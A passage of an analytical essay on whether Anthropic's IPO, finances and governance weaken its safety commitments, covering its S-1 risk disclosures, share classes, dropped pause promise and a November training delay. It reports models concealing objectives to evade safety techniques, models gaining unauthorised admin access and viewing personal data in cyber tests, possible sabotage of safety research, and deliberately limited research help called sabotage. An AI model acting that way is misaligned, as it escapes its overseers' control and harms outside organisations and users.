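The third charge is the hardest to judge. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop US states from regulating AI, and he now wants a federal law that lets states go further in most areas. A company can support strict rules in general while trying to soften particular bills, so the charge has to be checked bill by bill.

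Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied directly to the statement. Amodei's essay, published 12 days later, is the closest thing to an answer. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The critics can also point to Anthropic's finances. During a long pause, the company would soon lose customers, who mostly buy its newest models, and it would still owe its suppliers for compute. As its revenue and spending commitments grow, it has more to lose by stopping.

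Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, announced on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). One resignation is little evidence of what the rest of the staff think, but this one drew a lot of public attention to the risk.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic used about 90 pages of its S-1 to describe risks, but Mowshowitz concluded that the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

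He is right about the grammar. The sentence, which appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic reports that some people worry about a catastrophe but doesn't say that the company does. This is much weaker than what its chief executive says in public.

Anthropic was more direct about other dangers. It warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case a model found a password, used it to get administrator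 access and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

These passages are evidence that Anthropic did not hide the danger. They are weaker evidence that it is committed to safety, because a company selling shares has a strong legal reason to list everything that might go wrong.

Anthropic described ways that safety and sales can hurt each other. According to Mills, the company acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. It also warned that it can lose customers over safety, and gave its dispute with the Pentagon as an example.

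Profit gives Anthropic some reason to make Claude safe, since a bank won't want to buy an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. But this incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Beyond that, other people would bear the losses. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

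Mowshowitz's strongest claim is that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its plan to speed up research with AI works. The passages that Nolan and Mills report fit this reading but don't go quite as far. In them, Anthropic says that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, and that it needs the best models to succeed. CAIS evidently reads the filing much as Mowshowitz does, since it objects to the same plan.

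The plan also creates a safety problem. If Claude does the research meant to make it safe, a model with the wrong goals could spoil that research or weaken the next model's training. Anthropic lists this among its risks. Its commercial strategy therefore depends on using AI for the work where a hidden fault would do the most harm.

### Who can choose safety over profit

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must consider its public purpose and the people its conduct materially affects, as well as its shareholders. This gives directors legal protection if they give up profit for safety, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

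Voting power matters more. Anthropic divides it among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
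| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. They choose most of the board, which can support or replace the chief executive. If the trustees thought Anthropic was taking too much risk, they could appoint directors who agreed.

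Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, even if they all vote together. An investor who wanted Anthropic to release a dangerous model sooner could complain or sell their shares, but would need the founders' support to replace a director. This weakens the claim that going public puts Wall Street in charge.

Investors can still influence the company in other ways. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a falling share price makes it harder to keep staff. The company may also need to raise more money, and some of Google's promised investment depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets.

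According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. The filing's cover is consistent with this but doesn't describe a power to overrule the Trust. It says that the Trust "generally" has the authority to choose its directors and that employees vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

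If he is right, the founders have the most power to choose between safety and profit, because they can ignore shareholders who want more profit and, with the employees' help, trustees who want more caution. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic's voting structure does much less to protect against a sincere mistake by the founders than against greedy investors.

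### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a promise to pause if the safeguards fell behind, whatever other companies did. Anthropic removed that unilateral promise in February 2026.

In its revised policy, Anthropic said that some future safeguards might be difficult or impossible unless the industry acted together (*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026). It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to allow for outside review. In June it said it favoured a pause if several leading labs in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

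Anthropic argues coherently that if it stopped alone, customers could move to OpenAI or Google, and the dangerous research would continue there. But a promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it is expensive, because a company doesn't need a promise to do what already suits it. Risk reports give outsiders more information but don't guarantee that Anthropic will act on it. The February decision is the critics' best evidence. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round the same month, though the timing doesn't show that investors influenced the change.

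Anthropic was also giving up sales that month. It had refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

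Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so it could easily afford the loss. The refusal still shows that Anthropic will accept a serious commercial risk on principle. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down, because the dispute was about how a customer could use Claude and didn't require delaying a model.

Anthropic deliberately limited some of the AI research skills of Fable 5.2, one of its newest models. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a user who was so annoyed by Claude's performance on AI research that he built a tool to send that work to OpenAI's or Google's models. Anthropic lost the sale and the research went ahead anyway, which is what it says would happen if it paused alone. A cynic could add that the limit also makes Claude less useful to anyone trying to build a competitor.

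### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

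He also said that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, he said, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much these steps would slow AI down. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The last row is a longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require.

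| Step | Estimated median effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days with every new model | About 2 months later, and about 3.5 to 5 months later |

A six-week delay to pretraining sets Anthropic back by a few days because its other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the researchers will have had six more weeks to improve their methods, so the AI model should be better than the one they would have begun in November. Lifland thinks the model used for the estimate slightly understates the delay.

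The same reasoning suggests Anthropic lost little from the delay. If it put Anthropic's sales six weeks behind, each later quarter would bring in about $2.5 billion less, assuming revenue otherwise kept growing by $5.4 billion a quarter. If it put them only two or three days behind, the loss would be about $150 million a quarter. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the delay barely slows the arrival of dangerous AI, it may not reduce Anthropic's lead much either.

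However, the estimate is a better guide to whether Anthropic is slowing the race than to whether it is making its next model safer. Slowing AI down wasn't the main purpose, and six weeks could be very valuable if Anthropic uses them to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model, even if the model arrives only a few days later.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public claim would risk exposure by a whistleblower. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who may be able to check the claim.

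*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Anthropic's training delay in the morning, and the company's shares rose about 16% that day. The rise may have had other causes, and investors might react differently to a delay that threatened sales.

The pause on releases could be much more expensive if it lasts. Opus 5.5 will be six months old in March 2027. If the filters still aren't ready by then, Anthropic will have to either release a model that doesn't meet the company's own standard or ask customers to stay with an ageing one.

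Lifland welcomes the November measures but wants far more. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. The two agree on several proposed rules, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, so they mainly disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe.

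### Evidence that would count for either side

Anthropic's plan to restart pretraining in January is an early test. The company's case would be stronger if the embedded evaluators reported that it had met the higher standard, or if it extended the delay because it hadn't. Restarting on time with no sign that security or alignment had improved would support suspicions of a public relations exercise.

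Anthropic's decisions in a bad quarter would reveal more about its priorities than those it made in November, when it had more than $200 billion available and could afford to be careful. If its revenue were falling and OpenAI had just released a better model, holding back its own model would be strong evidence that Anthropic puts safety first. The critics would have strong evidence if Anthropic weakened the policy again under those conditions, or if it lobbied against one of Amodei's five proposals once a bill had a real chance of passing.

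Outsiders can also check one prediction of the Race to the Top. If Amodei is right, rivals should adopt practices such as embedded evaluators and waiting periods after Anthropic does, before any law requires them to. He notes that the White House has since advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, which is mildly encouraging. But Anthropic's influence is hard to isolate, because rivals may also be reacting to government pressure or to the public alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. Critics would expect rivals to respond to Anthropic's revenue by training larger models sooner. Both could happen, and researchers would then have to work out whether the added safeguards reduce the danger more than the added speed increases it.
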